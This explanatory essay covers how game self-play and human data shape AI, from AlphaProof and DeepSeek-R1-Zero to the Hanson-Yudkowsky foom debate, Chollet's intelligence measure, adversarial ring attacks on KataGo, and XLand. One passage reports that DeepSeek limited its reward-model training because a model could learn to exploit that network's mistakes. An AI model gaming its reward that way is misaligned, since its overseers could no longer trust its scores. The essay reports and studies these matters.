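The program works in Lean, a formal language for mathematics with a built-in proof checker, and treats a proof as a one-player game. The position is a list of what the program still has to prove and what it may assume. A move is a tactic, a short command that changes the list. For example, to prove that every natural number n is even or odd, the program can begin with the tactic "intro n", which means "take any n". It then has to prove only that this n is even or odd. Lean works out the exact result of each tactic and rejects any that do not apply.

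The program loses one point for each step, so shorter proofs score higher. If a tactic splits the task into separate parts, only the longest part counts. With parts of three and seven steps, the program therefore loses seven points, not ten.

As Chen and Jiang describe it, DeepMind trained the network in three stages:

1. The network learned to predict hundreds of billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of computer code and mathematical text.
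2. It learned to imitate the next tactic in proofs that people had written in Lean, from collections such as the library Mathlib.
3. It practised by reinforcement learning on about 80 million formal statements.

People had written far too few formal problems for the third stage, so DeepMind trained a version of its language model Gemini to translate ordinary problems into Lean. The model turned about a million problems, from school exercises to competition questions, into the 80 million statements. The translations did not have to be accurate, because a mistranslated problem is still an exact statement that the program can practice proving or disproving.

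The training system favours problems that AlphaProof has not yet solved or solves only some of the time. For each problem, the network proposes likely tactics, Lean runs them, and the network estimates how many steps remain. A tree search, adapted from AlphaZero's, uses these estimates to decide what to try next. If a proof has several parts, the search first tries the one that looks hardest, because the longest part determines the score. The network then trains on the proofs and disproofs the search finds, as AlphaGo Zero's network trained on the results of its own search.

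For a very hard problem, AlphaProof repeats the process on a small scale. A language model writes many variants of the problem, some simpler, some more general and some only similar, and AlphaProof practises on them, sometimes for days. The easier variants provide rewards long before the original problem does. This stage is the closest to self-play because programs supply the problems, whereas people wrote the original problems for the main training, but AlphaProof still has no opponent at any stage.

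DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest of the year, which only five contestants solved. Another program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, but neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, both former Olympiad gold medallists, marked the proofs. Together, the programs scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

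The system had help that no contestant gets. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the programs needed up to three days for some problems, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. For questions such as "find all functions for which this is true", AlphaProof proved the answers but did not find them. A reader quoted the *Nature* paper's explanation in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), a thread started by Wieser, one of AlphaProof's developers. The public Gemini 1.5 Pro model, which could run Python code and had some hand-written examples to follow, had generated hundreds of candidate answers, and the correct one was among them every time.

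AlphaProof also depends on what people have already put into Lean. Chen and Jiang note that DeepMind needed a separate geometry program because Lean's libraries covered too little geometry, and that research often requires new concepts that no library contains. Training took tens of thousands of TPU-days. The *Nature* paper notes limitations on other kinds of difficult problems, according to Nature Asia (2025).

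AlphaProof is a clear success for human data followed by practice. But it received human text, proofs and problems, so its success cannot show which of these it needed.

### Practice without demonstrations

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Developers usually train a pretrained model to imitate worked solutions before they start reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this stage because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The model's name recalls AlphaGo Zero, but unlike that system, it started as a fully pretrained language model, DeepSeek-V3-Base.

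The model practised on questions in mathematics, programming and logic, and simple rules or test programs checked its answers. It wrote 16 answers to each question. An answer earned a reward r for being correct and for following a set format. The training method then compared each answer with the other 15:

A = (r − average of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Training makes an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. Suppose all 16 answers follow the format, and a correct one earns 1 extra point. If only one is correct, its A is 3.87, and each wrong answer has an A of −0.26. If eight are correct, each correct answer has an A of 1, and each wrong answer has an A of −1. A rare success therefore has a large effect. But if all 16 are wrong, their rewards are identical, and the model learns nothing from the question.

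Before this training, the model already answered 15.6% of the questions correctly on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. If a model has that chance of success on a question, at least one of 16 attempts will be correct 93% of the time. A model with random weights would produce meaningless text and almost never earn a reward.

After 10,400 training steps the score had risen to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. The model had written about 5.3 million answers, slightly more than the 4.9 million games AlphaGo Zero played in its first run. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. At one stage it suddenly used the word "wait" much more often. Nobody had given it worked examples of this behaviour after pretraining, but its pretraining text includes many examples of people correcting themselves. Researchers still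 dispute whether such training adds new abilities or makes a model use existing ones more reliably.

Practice also left DeepSeek-R1-Zero with reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and general questions. To fix these problems, DeepSeek built a second model, R1, and first trained it on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for staying in one language, which slightly lowered the model's scores.

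For tasks without a checkable answer, DeepSeek based rewards on a neural network that predicts which response people would prefer. It used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second round of training, because using them for longer could teach the model to exploit the network's mistakes. Demonstrations of reasoning were unnecessary for high scores in mathematics, but DeepSeek still relied on human text at the start and an imperfect substitute for human judgement at the end.

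### Amplify, then distil

In October 2017, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, wrote in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* that AlphaGo Zero's method might extend to tasks with no winner. In his view, the system's search amplifies its network, and training then distils the result by teaching the network to choose the search's moves without running the search.

Tree search is only one way to amplify a policy. Christiano suggested that a question-answering system could break a hard question into parts and answer each one separately. To advise a town on whether to build a bridge, for example, it could estimate the traffic, the cost and the effect on the ferry, then combine the answers. Training would teach the system to give the combined answer directly. In the next round, it could use this skill to answer one part of a harder question. The system could also think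 about a question for longer by calling itself many times.

Christiano's main concern was safety. He doubted that anyone could write a reward that accurately measured what people care about, and hoped that a system with good aims would keep them if all it did was think for longer. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) developed the proposal as iterated amplification, which builds a training signal for hard problems from solutions to easier ones.

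The method depends on several assumptions:

- The starting policy is already competent enough to divide up a question sensibly. If people are to trust the result, its aims must also be close to right. Pretraining now supplies much of the competence.
- Hard questions can be divided into parts that the current policy can handle.
- The combined answer is better than the one the policy would have given directly. If a question has eight parts and the system gets each part right 95% of the time, all eight are right only 66% of the time. Training on these answers makes the system worse at any question it could already answer directly with better odds than that.
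- Distillation copies the improvement without adding new faults. One commenter on Christiano's post thought that making this step safe was the hardest part of the plan.

Go has a safeguard against accumulated error. Another commenter observed that every game eventually has a winner, even if both sides play terribly, which keeps the network's estimates tied to reality. Someone agreed in reply that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general. Without something like a finished game, a system could become steadily more confident in its own mistakes.

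DeepSeek-R1-Zero provides a small example of amplification without a verifier. Its score on the AIME rose from 77.9% to 86.7% when the developers took the most common of several answers to each problem. They could distill this improvement by training a model to give the most common answer on its first attempt. This would help on problems the model usually gets right, but where most of its answers share the same error, it would reinforce that error.

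Yudkowsky questioned the safety assumption in an essay for MIRI. He argued that a system made of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning as a whole, because each part may carry out its piece of a calculation without understanding what the calculation is for. His objection concerns the system's aims and would apply even if amplification made it highly capable.

### New mathematics in 2026

If practice can make programs better than the people they learned from, those programs should produce correct results that people had not found. Mathematics is the best place to look for such results because it has many open questions and an exact standard of proof.

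By July 2025, language models had overtaken AlphaProof's Olympiad score. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that an experimental general-purpose model from OpenAI solved five of that year's six problems for 35 points, enough for gold. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. Former Olympiad medallists marked them, but not on behalf of the IMO. Gemini Deep Think, a Google DeepMind model, got the same score with official certification. Olympiad problems already have solutions, so these results show that the models matched very good students, not that they went beyond human knowledge.

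People then tried AI on the hundreds of open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom has collected on a website. Some early claims of success failed an obvious check for earlier solutions. Problem 397, for instance, had appeared in a 2012 test for selecting China's Olympiad team. The claim for Problem 728 was stronger. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro wrote an informal argument, and Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic, turned it into a Lean proof in January 2026. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls it the first Erdős problem recognised as solved autonomously by AI with no earlier solution found in the literature. However, the website's wording had been vague, which left it unclear what Erdős had meant to ask. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* also classes the problem as minor and within reach of known methods.

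DeepMind made a more systematic attempt with Aletheia, a research agent based on Gemini Deep Think that searches the literature and revises its own proofs. Aletheia went through about 700 of the Erdős problems listed as open. Chen and Jiang count four that it solved by itself and nine for which it helped find existing solutions in obscure papers. Human experts confirmed that the four solutions were correct and found no record of earlier ones. *LeanMarathon* (2026) presents a system that translates written mathematics into Lean. That system has since produced a complete formal proof of Aletheia's result on Problem 1051.

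AlphaProof's successor, AlphaProof Nexus, writes its proofs in Lean from the start. Aarhus University reports in *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* that the system resolved 9 of 353 Erdős problems, including two questions from 1970. It also proved 44 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences.

Later, general-purpose language models did better on the same OEIS conjectures. *OEIS Open* (2026) gave each model one attempt at each of the 492, with a limit of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30%, GPT-5.5 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%, compared with 9% for AlphaProof Nexus. Here a model could succeed by either proving or disproving a conjecture, and a program verified every proof.

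A Lean proof is the easiest kind to check independently, because once the developer releases the file, anyone can run the checker. DeepMind reported 44 OEIS proofs, but *OEIS Open* found only 38 in the public collection. Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement matches what a mathematician meant to ask, or whether someone has already answered it. Both are serious risks for the OEIS conjectures, which a program translated into Lean. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out that most open problems require a general proof rather than an object, such as a counterexample, that a short program could check. Scoring these problems automatically therefore requires formal verification.

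Human referees can judge more than Lean can. In June 2026 First Proof, an initiative run by mathematicians, published the results of testing four AI systems on ten new research problems. About thirty expert referees marked the solutions without knowing which system had written them. The best system, ProofCouncil, solved six. The problems had never been published, so the systems could not have found the solutions online. But *FrontierMath Erdős* notes that the people who set First Proof's problems had already solved them, so here too the systems caught up with human experts but did not surpass them.

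*Quo Vadis?* (August 2026) cautioned that the Erdős solutions from AlphaProof Nexus had not yet appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. It also mentioned a result in graph theory, the mathematics of networks, where Claude Opus helped settle a conjecture about closed routes that visit every point once. The computer scientist Donald Knuth described that result as evidence of a dramatic advance in automated deduction and creative problem solving.

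The AI's share of the credit varies from case to case. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes one paper in which an AI assistant helped only with early exploration and the mathematicians wrote the final proofs themselves, and another in which the authors credited key technical steps to a Gemini research agent.

Together these results show that systems trained first on human data can add to human knowledge, though so far mostly on narrow questions. They are much weaker evidence about what gave the systems this ability. Laboratories rarely disclose how much of their models' training is self-play, so outsiders cannot tell how much practice, pretraining and long searches during the attempt each contributed to a new proof. The OEIS comparison might mean that broad pretraining helps more than specialised practice in Lean, but the winning models may also have had a great deal of specialised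 practice.

### Can practice remove human habits?

Silver and Sutton object that human data gives a program human habits and errors as well as human knowledge. Practice may then only refine a way of thinking that the program should have abandoned. AlphaGo Master, which started from human games, lost heavily to AlphaGo Zero, though differences in design explain part of the result.

Training by reward makes this worry more concrete, because a model can be rewarded only for what it tries, and pretraining determines what it is likely to try. Suppose the best approach to a problem is so foreign to human mathematics that the model would try it once in a million answers. A batch of 16 answers will almost never include it, so the reward will almost never make it more common. AlphaGo Zero added noise to its search so that it could try any legal move, but a language model has far too many possible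 sentences for noise to help much.

Supporters of human data can reply that practice does change habits when a verifier corrects them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's writing moved so far from ordinary human writing that people found it hard to read. DeepSeek penalised the model for departing from a reference copy of itself, but the penalty was small, and every 400 steps the latest version became the new reference, so the changes could add up. Chen and Jiang report that AlphaProof sometimes finds correct proofs that differ from the known human ones and may be shorter. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a general-purpose system that resolved a prominent, long-standing open problem with a surprising construction that experts had missed, so human data had not confined that system to ideas people had already had.

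This reply is convincing for mathematics and code, where a false step earns no reward, but much less so where nothing checks the answer. A language model trained on the medical books of 1700 would recommend bleeding patients, and practice at algebra would not correct that advice. The model would need data on how many of the patients recovered.

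## What AlphaGo Zero proves about general intelligence

In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero was evidence against Robin Hanson's view that AI advances slowly, by accumulating knowledge. Hanson replied that it was hardly evidence at all. They were arguing about how fast one AI project might overtake the rest of the world, and neither claimed that self-play alone could produce a general mind. But their disagreement depends on whether general intelligence comes from a few powerful methods or from a large amount of specific knowledge and skills, and that question matters for self-play too.

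### Architecture against content

Hanson and Yudkowsky began the argument in 2008 on a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts, along with a debate they held in person in 2011. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a sudden jump in which one AI becomes far more intelligent than anything else within weeks or even hours. Hanson gave a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 10%.

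Yudkowsky thought that intelligence depended mostly on architecture, and that good architecture depended on deep insights. He guessed that about ten such insights separated the AI of the time from human ability, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the book's predictions.

Hanson compared minds to cities. Cities such as New York work well because people have got many details right, and he thought the same was true of minds. Nobody expects a brilliant theorist to discover a formula for cities and build one that is suddenly far better. He also cited research finding that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. He expected the abilities of future superintelligences to come "mainly from vast mental content and computational resources".

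Both men used the same arithmetic to reach opposite conclusions. Yudkowsky's example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team in the 1960s built tools to help it build better tools. Suppose a team improves a tool by 50%, but the tool accounts for only 5% of the team's performance. The team gains 2.5%, too little to keep the process going. If the tool accounts for half of the team's performance, the gain is 25%. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI able to redesign its own thinking would gain far more than Engelbart's team did.

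Hanson applied the same reasoning to the brain. In conversation notes published by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (2016), he argues that the brain seems to consist of many modules, and that the more modules a system has, the less it gains from improving any one. In Go, a single learning method accounts for nearly all of a program's performance. The two men disagreed about whether the same is true of general intelligence.

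### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, sets out an argument that can be put in five steps:

1. People built up knowledge of Go over centuries and taught it to their children. AlphaGo Zero used none of it and became stronger than the programs that had.
2. Its design was simpler than its predecessor's.
3. One laboratory built it without relying on specialised parts from many other companies. In about two years, Go programs went from being no threat to professionals to being far beyond them.
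4. If Hanson is right, accumulated knowledge and the need for many specialised parts should prevent a single project from gaining so quickly.
5. Accumulated knowledge is therefore a weaker barrier to rapid progress than Hanson supposed.

Yudkowsky called the result "an element of evidence" and conceded that Go is a closed system, in which a program can learn everything by playing itself. He also accepted that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI, because it lacked whatever lets people do so many different things. But he thought this helped his case, because if progress is going to be slow even after AI acquires that ability, he would not have expected it to be so fast beforehand.

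Yudkowsky then argued against dismissing Go as a special case. People also had everything they needed to learn Go, yet they took centuries to discover what the program learned in three days. A defender of Hanson would have to assume that the world contains facts that are very slow to learn, even for a mind that thinks that fast, that people gathered these facts over centuries, and that an AI could not quickly absorb them, although people learn them from each other. Yudkowsky called this a "world-wrecking assumption", because relying on it would be disastrous if it were false. He asked people to write it down and watch for evidence against it.

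### Hanson's reply

Hanson praised AlphaGo Zero's developers and agreed that an economy based on AI could grow much faster than today's. But he doubted that one small system could outdo the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy's.

Hanson pointed out that computer science already has many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs. Sorting algorithms order lists faster than any clerk. Linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, makes better predictions than people do and needs little more than arithmetic on tables of numbers. These tools are useful almost everywhere, yet all of them together have not come close to producing general intelligence. Hanson saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool. He expected researchers to find others and saw no reason to think this was the last one they would need.

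Programmers who have these tools still solve most problems by combining them in complicated ways, and their main difficulty is usually controlling the complexity. Hanson wrote that architecture can matter a great deal within a simple tool, but that in a large system it matters much less than the mass of detail. He said he had meant this when he denied that architecture was the key to general AI.

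On this view, the best evidence about how complex a general mind must be is the complexity of systems that already have broad abilities, arguably including the human brain. Researchers could also examine the broadest software available, even if it falls far short of general intelligence. Hanson thought one capable program built mainly from one tool could not be much evidence either way.

Hanson acknowledged that if a few simple tools and some data were enough for nearly every job, the first team to find the last missing tool might leave everyone else behind. He thought this unlikely, but agreed that nobody could easily prove either view wrong.

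### Does the argument hold?

AlphaGo Zero needed no human knowledge of Go, but that knowledge is unusual because the rules determine which moves are good. A player could in principle work out everything in the Go books from them. A reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that nobody can work out facts about China this way. People who have never been there know about it only from others, and the reader expected a general AI to learn most of what it knows from people too.

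The contrast between three days and several centuries also changes when AlphaGo Zero is compared with one person instead of all of civilisation. Another reader estimated that people have played about 5 trillion games of Go, assuming that 120 million serious players each played two games a day for 60 years. AlphaGo Zero played about 5 million in its first run, so it learned from about a millionth as many games as civilisation had. But the same assumptions give one person about 44,000 games in a lifetime, and the program needed more than a hundred times as many. A human professional needs so few partly because earlier players passed on what they had learned. The estimate therefore suggests that inherited knowledge helps human learners a great deal, even in Go. Other readers objected that professionals also learn by solving Go problems and discussing positions, so the estimate is only a rough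 guide.

Yudkowsky's claim about the simplicity of the design is better supported, because DeepMind's Go programs grew stronger as the team removed hand-made parts. One of Hanson's readers argued that the new tool had taken over work that once required a combination of tools, which was already a small step in the direction Hanson considered unlikely.

The method was also more general than some people expected. A reader posting as gjm doubted that it would suit chess, where very fast search with simple scoring worked so well that the best program might not use a neural network at all. Within weeks AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish. gjm was impressed but only partly persuaded. By gjm's rough estimate, AlphaZero had about 5,000 times as much processing power, and Stockfish might have improved by a similar amount with the same advantage. Either way, the method had spread only to other games with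 exact rules and no hidden information.

The inference from board games to general intelligence is much weaker. When the first AlphaGo appeared, Yudkowsky suggested that it had captured something fundamental, since people play Go with the same brain they use for everything else. A participant in the forum thread *[Link] AlphaGo* objected that this reasoning "proves too much", because people also play checkers and chess with that brain, and programs that mastered those games did not lead to general intelligence. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, Hanson similarly said that people in the 1960s had assumed that anything able to play chess well could do everything else.

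In the same interview Hanson conceded that AlphaGo was a "lump", a bigger advance by one team than steady progress by everyone would produce. But he thought computer science had produced comparable lumps for 70 years. He offered only loose evidence for this, the fairly smooth improvement of locomotives since about 1800 and the spread of citations among academic papers, neither of which measures how much a new AI method can add.

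Yudkowsky's argument that progress should not have been so fast before AI became general also has a problem. Hanson had always allowed for rapid progress on narrow tasks, so only a broader result than mastery of Go could contradict him.

### How far one result should move anyone

The strength of AlphaGo Zero as evidence for or against a theory depends on how likely each theory made such a result beforehand. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* lists no forecast about Go by either man. Yudkowsky admitted he would not have predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress. He explained that events had turned out more extreme than his own position.

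Other forecasts changed quickly. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that Go programs might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at the same rate. Just before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in March 2016, forecasts on two public forecasting sites put its chance of winning at about 65%.

Bayes' rule shows how to turn such probabilities into a change of belief. Let F be the theory that a few powerful methods are enough for general intelligence, and D the theory that it takes a mass of detail. Then

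odds of F after the result = odds of F before × P(result if F) / P(result if D)

Suppose Carla and David both think a result like AlphaGo Zero had a 60% chance of happening by 2017 if F is true. Carla gives it only a 10% chance if D is true, because she would then expect Go to require a mass of detail too. David gives it 50%, because he expects simple tools to master narrow tasks sometimes even if D is true. The result multiplies Carla's odds of F against D by 6 and David's by 1.2.

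| Belief in F beforehand | Carla's belief afterwards | David's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 1% |
| 10% | 40% | 12% |
| 50% | 86% | 55% |

Carla reacts much as Yudkowsky did, and David as Hanson did. They can agree on every fact about Go and on how likely the result was if F is true. They disagree only about how surprising AlphaGo Zero would be if general intelligence required a mass of detail.

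Hanson added that people should count the times when nothing happens. A big terrorist attack is weak evidence that attacks are becoming more common, but every day without one is evidence that they are not. Suppose the chance of a breakthrough each year is 30% under F and 20% under D. A year with a breakthrough multiplies the odds of F by 1.5, and a year without one multiplies them by 0.875. One year with a breakthrough and three years without one therefore multiply the odds by 1.5 × 0.875³, or almost exactly 1. Anyone who updates only when there is an announcement will drift towards Yudkowsky's view, whether or not it is right.

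Yudkowsky's lost bet does not refute his argument. If the result had a 4% chance under his theory and a 1% chance under Hanson's, it would still favour his theory by a factor of four. But because he lost the bet, he cannot count AlphaGo among his successful predictions.

### Simple design, human content

During the 2017 exchange, a reader who leaned towards Hanson said two kinds of evidence would favour Yudkowsky: a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform, and a long record of AI systems gaining ability without becoming more complex.

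Language models have since provided something close to that record. Most of them use the transformer, a general-purpose design for neural networks, and a single trained model can translate, write programs and answer questions about law. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much of it applied equally to OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. A simple, standard design with plenty of computing power had beaten many specialised programs without extra training for each task, and a bigger version a year later was substantially better.

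This is much stronger evidence against Hanson than AlphaGo Zero was, because the ability is broad. He can reply that the detail is still there, in the billions of weights a model acquires during training, even if the program that trained it is short. That is fair, but he had expected people to develop and combine the necessary parts, and here a training algorithm did most of that work.

However, language models learned from an enormous amount of human writing. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that Google's PaLM 2 paper lists 18 authors for its data section, more than for its architecture section. The success of language models therefore supports Yudkowsky's view that the design can be simple and Hanson's view that content is important.

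Part of Yudkowsky's challenge was whether people should rely on AI being unable to absorb human knowledge quickly. They clearly should not, because developers can train a model in months on what people took centuries to write. Accumulated knowledge is therefore a weaker barrier to rapid progress, as Yudkowsky said, but only because the models learn it from people. AlphaGo Zero instead rediscovered the knowledge it needed for Go, but no program has yet gained the breadth of a language model that way.

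### Whose predictions did better?

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* checks seven claims against what had happened by 2023. The table lists each claim in the form Yudkowsky would have favoured, with an objection from the readers' comments.

| Claim | Verdict | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising approach | Yudkowsky | One reader still thought it the right approach |
| AI will arrive before computer copies of human brains | Yudkowsky, by a little | Real AI may still be far off |
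| AIs will find it hard to exchange what they have learned | Hanson | Developers mostly train each new model from scratch |
| Improvements in one AI project will rarely help another | Hanson | One model's adjustments to its weights are nearly useless to another |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson | Researchers in 2008 might have gained more from today's algorithms than from today's chips |
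| Human content matters little with the right architecture | Unclear | One reader would award this to Hanson |
| Simple architectures will work across many subjects | Unclear | One reader would award this to Yudkowsky |

The review concludes that Hanson probably did a little better, though it allows for anything from a tie to a clear win. The result depends heavily on which claims a judge includes and how much weight each gets. Two of Hanson's three wins concern sharing between AI projects, which has little to do with whether a program needs human knowledge. The review finds the original statements of the two claims closest to the AlphaGo Zero dispute too vague to score.

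The clearest evidence against Yudkowsky concerns computing power. He had estimated that a mind about as intelligent as a human could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996. According to figures in the comments, better algorithms made training about 44 times more efficient between 2012 and 2020, while the computing power used in a training run grew more than 10,000-fold. Other readers disputed what the 44-fold figure measures. AlphaZero also fits Hanson's expectation that progress would come from using old methods on cheaper hardware, since it ran a loop much like Samuel's on thousands of chips.

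Yudkowsky has claimed GPT-3 as a success for his side because, he says, Hanson did not expect such a system to exist. The reviewer searched the book but could not find the prediction that Yudkowsky remembered making about simple, general architectures. One reader who generally preferred Yudkowsky's arguments still considered his dismissal of huge, simple neural networks a major mistake. Another thought Hanson's theory implied that such networks could not work. If both readers are right, neither man foresaw that a simple network could gain broad abilities by learning to predict human text.

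## Whether skill at games carries over to other problems

Language models got their broad abilities from human text. Whether practice at games can give a program similar breadth is partly a question of measurement, because superb play at one game may reflect a general ability to learn or just an enormous amount of practice.

### Skill and what it costs

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet distinguishes a system's skill at a task from how efficiently it acquires new skills, and defines intelligence as that efficiency. He argues that developers can give a system any level of skill by supplying unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited training data.

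Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 possible positions. A program could play itself until it had a table of the best move for each one, and it would then never lose. But the table would be useless on a four-by-four board. Go has far too many positions for a table, so AlphaGo Zero's network had to generalise to positions it had not seen. But these were all positions on the same board under the same rules, and another million games could always cover a few more of them.

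Skill at a game is better evidence of general ability in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have learned it with abilities that also work elsewhere. Chollet thinks this difference explains an old dispute. The writer Pamela McCorduck complained that whenever a computer did something new, such as playing good checkers, critics replied that it wasn't thinking. In his view the critics had a point, because the intelligence belonged to the researchers who had worked out how to build the program.

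Other definitions ignore the cost of learning. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed some 70 of them into the ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which says nothing about how much practice an agent may have first. Chollet's formula, much simplified, is

intelligence = average over many tasks of (skill reached × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knew before it started learning, and experience is what it took in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is high when the test differs a lot from the practice. If two programs each start with 10 units of priors and reach a skill of 0.8 at a new game with a difficulty of 0.5, each score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 divided by the sum of priors and experience. A program that needed 90 units of experience scores 0.4 / 100 = 0.004, and one that needed 9,990 scores 0.4 / 10,000 = 0.00004.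 The two play equally well, but the first is a hundred times as intelligent by this measure.

AlphaGo Zero would do poorly on efficiency, since it needed far more games than a person could play in a lifetime. A fair comparison would also have to count what the human player already knew about shapes, numbers and other people. Chollet doubts both that the human mind is a blank slate and that it is a collection of special-purpose programs.

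How efficiently a system learns hardly matters for Go, because self-play makes practice so easy to generate. Chollet accepts skill as the right measure when people want only the task exactly as specified. Efficiency matters when a system meets something its developers did not plan for and cannot simulate a million times, like a new disease or a quarrel between two particular families.

### Three claims about generality

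People who call a game-playing program "general" may mean any of these:

1. One algorithm can learn many games, starting afresh for each.
2. One trained agent can play many games, including some it has never seen.
3. One trained agent can handle problems unlike any game it has met.

DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, so the results support only the claim that one algorithm can learn different games. Such an algorithm could still be very useful, but applying it to medicine or law would require a simulator and a verifier for each field, and then training from scratch. Most researchers understand general intelligence to require an agent that can apply what it already knows to new problems, as people do when they change jobs.

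### The ring that Go programs cannot see

Even within one game, skill can be narrower than it looks. KataGo is a free Go program that learned by self-play, much as AlphaGo Zero did, and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained another program solely to beat KataGo.

Their most effective attack uses groups of stones that form a ring. In Go, a player captures a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it, whatever the group's shape. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring around some of the attacker's stones, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo plays on as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it.

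Searching further ahead does not solve the problem. The attack can beat KataGo even when KataGo runs ten million simulations per move, about 6,000 times as many as AlphaGo Zero used. This is presumably because the search evaluates the positions it reaches with the same network, which misjudges the ring in nearly all of them. The weakness isn't peculiar to KataGo, since the team's Go expert, an amateur, learned the attack and convincingly beat a range of superhuman programs without a computer's help.

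KataGo's developer tried to repair it by adding positions from the attacks to the training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that researchers then adapted the attacking program to the repaired KataGo of December 2023, and it won 65% of its games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move. In February 2024 the developer added positions from this attack and from another kind. The researchers adapted their program again, and it beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. The new rings were larger and more elongated, and the attacks differed in the shapes inside the ring. Those shapes hardly affect the best play, and a human can handle any of them easily.

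After KataGo was trained on examples of ring-shaped groups, a somewhat different ring defeated it again. It seems to have learned about particular rings. If it had learned the general rule that a surrounded group dies, the shape of the group would not matter. The repeat defeat is good evidence that KataGo relies partly on familiar patterns to handle capture, one of the most basic ideas in the game.

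There are reasons to be cautious about drawing broad conclusions from the attacks on KataGo. The repairs lowered the attackers' win rate, so they may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. The test is also harsher than any that people face, because nobody can play millions of practice games against a frozen copy of a professional to look for a flaw. Human experts might have equally strange blind spots that no one has had the means to find. Against ordinary opponents, KataGo still plays far better than the people who can beat it with this trick.

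The ring is the kind of blind spot that Tesauro warned of in self-play. Copies of one program rarely make large rings when they play each other, so the network gets little practice at judging them. A program that searches for weaknesses adds some of the missing variety, but at the scale available to KataGo's developer, it had not eliminated the blind spot by mid-2024.

### One agent for many games

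In XLand, DeepMind trained agents on a wide range of games from the start. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes a simulated 3D space in which a program generates both the worlds and the rules of the games, many of them multiplayer. The agents learned by reinforcement learning, without human demonstrations. DeepMind trained them in successive generations, each of which began by learning to imitate the best agent from the previous generation.

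An average score doesn't show how broadly capable an agent is. An agent that plays half the games perfectly and fails completely at the other half averages 50%, and so does an agent that scores 50% on every game. The researchers therefore put the scores for different tasks on a common scale, which they revised as the agents improved, and looked at percentiles across the tasks. At the tenth percentile, the first agent scores 0% and the second scores 50%.

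The final agents failed completely on only a small percentage of the tasks held back from training, and those were impossible for people too. The paper concludes that the results "hint at" the possibility of training generally capable agents this way.

DeepMind's next agent, AdA, had to work out new tasks by trying them. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) tested AdA and human players on 30 hand-written tasks that AdA had not seen in training, with several attempts at each. AdA's weights did not change during the test, so anything it learned from one attempt to the next had to be held in its memory.

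AdA and the human players both improved with repeated attempts, and on most tasks AdA's score rose at least as steeply as theirs, especially over the first few attempts. On over 80% of the wider set of test tasks, AdA scored higher with more attempts. This is an advance on OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, which had gained little or nothing on new tasks in their own simulator. The obvious difference is that AdA had practised on a huge variety of tasks, while the hide-and-seek agents had practised on one.

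XLand and AdA are good evidence that one trained agent can play many games, including new ones, but the new games came from the same simulator, with the same kinds of object and the same physics. By Chollet's measure, an assessment of how quickly AdA learned in the test must also account for its earlier training, which prepared it for exactly this family of tasks, whereas the human players' earlier experience came from everyday life.

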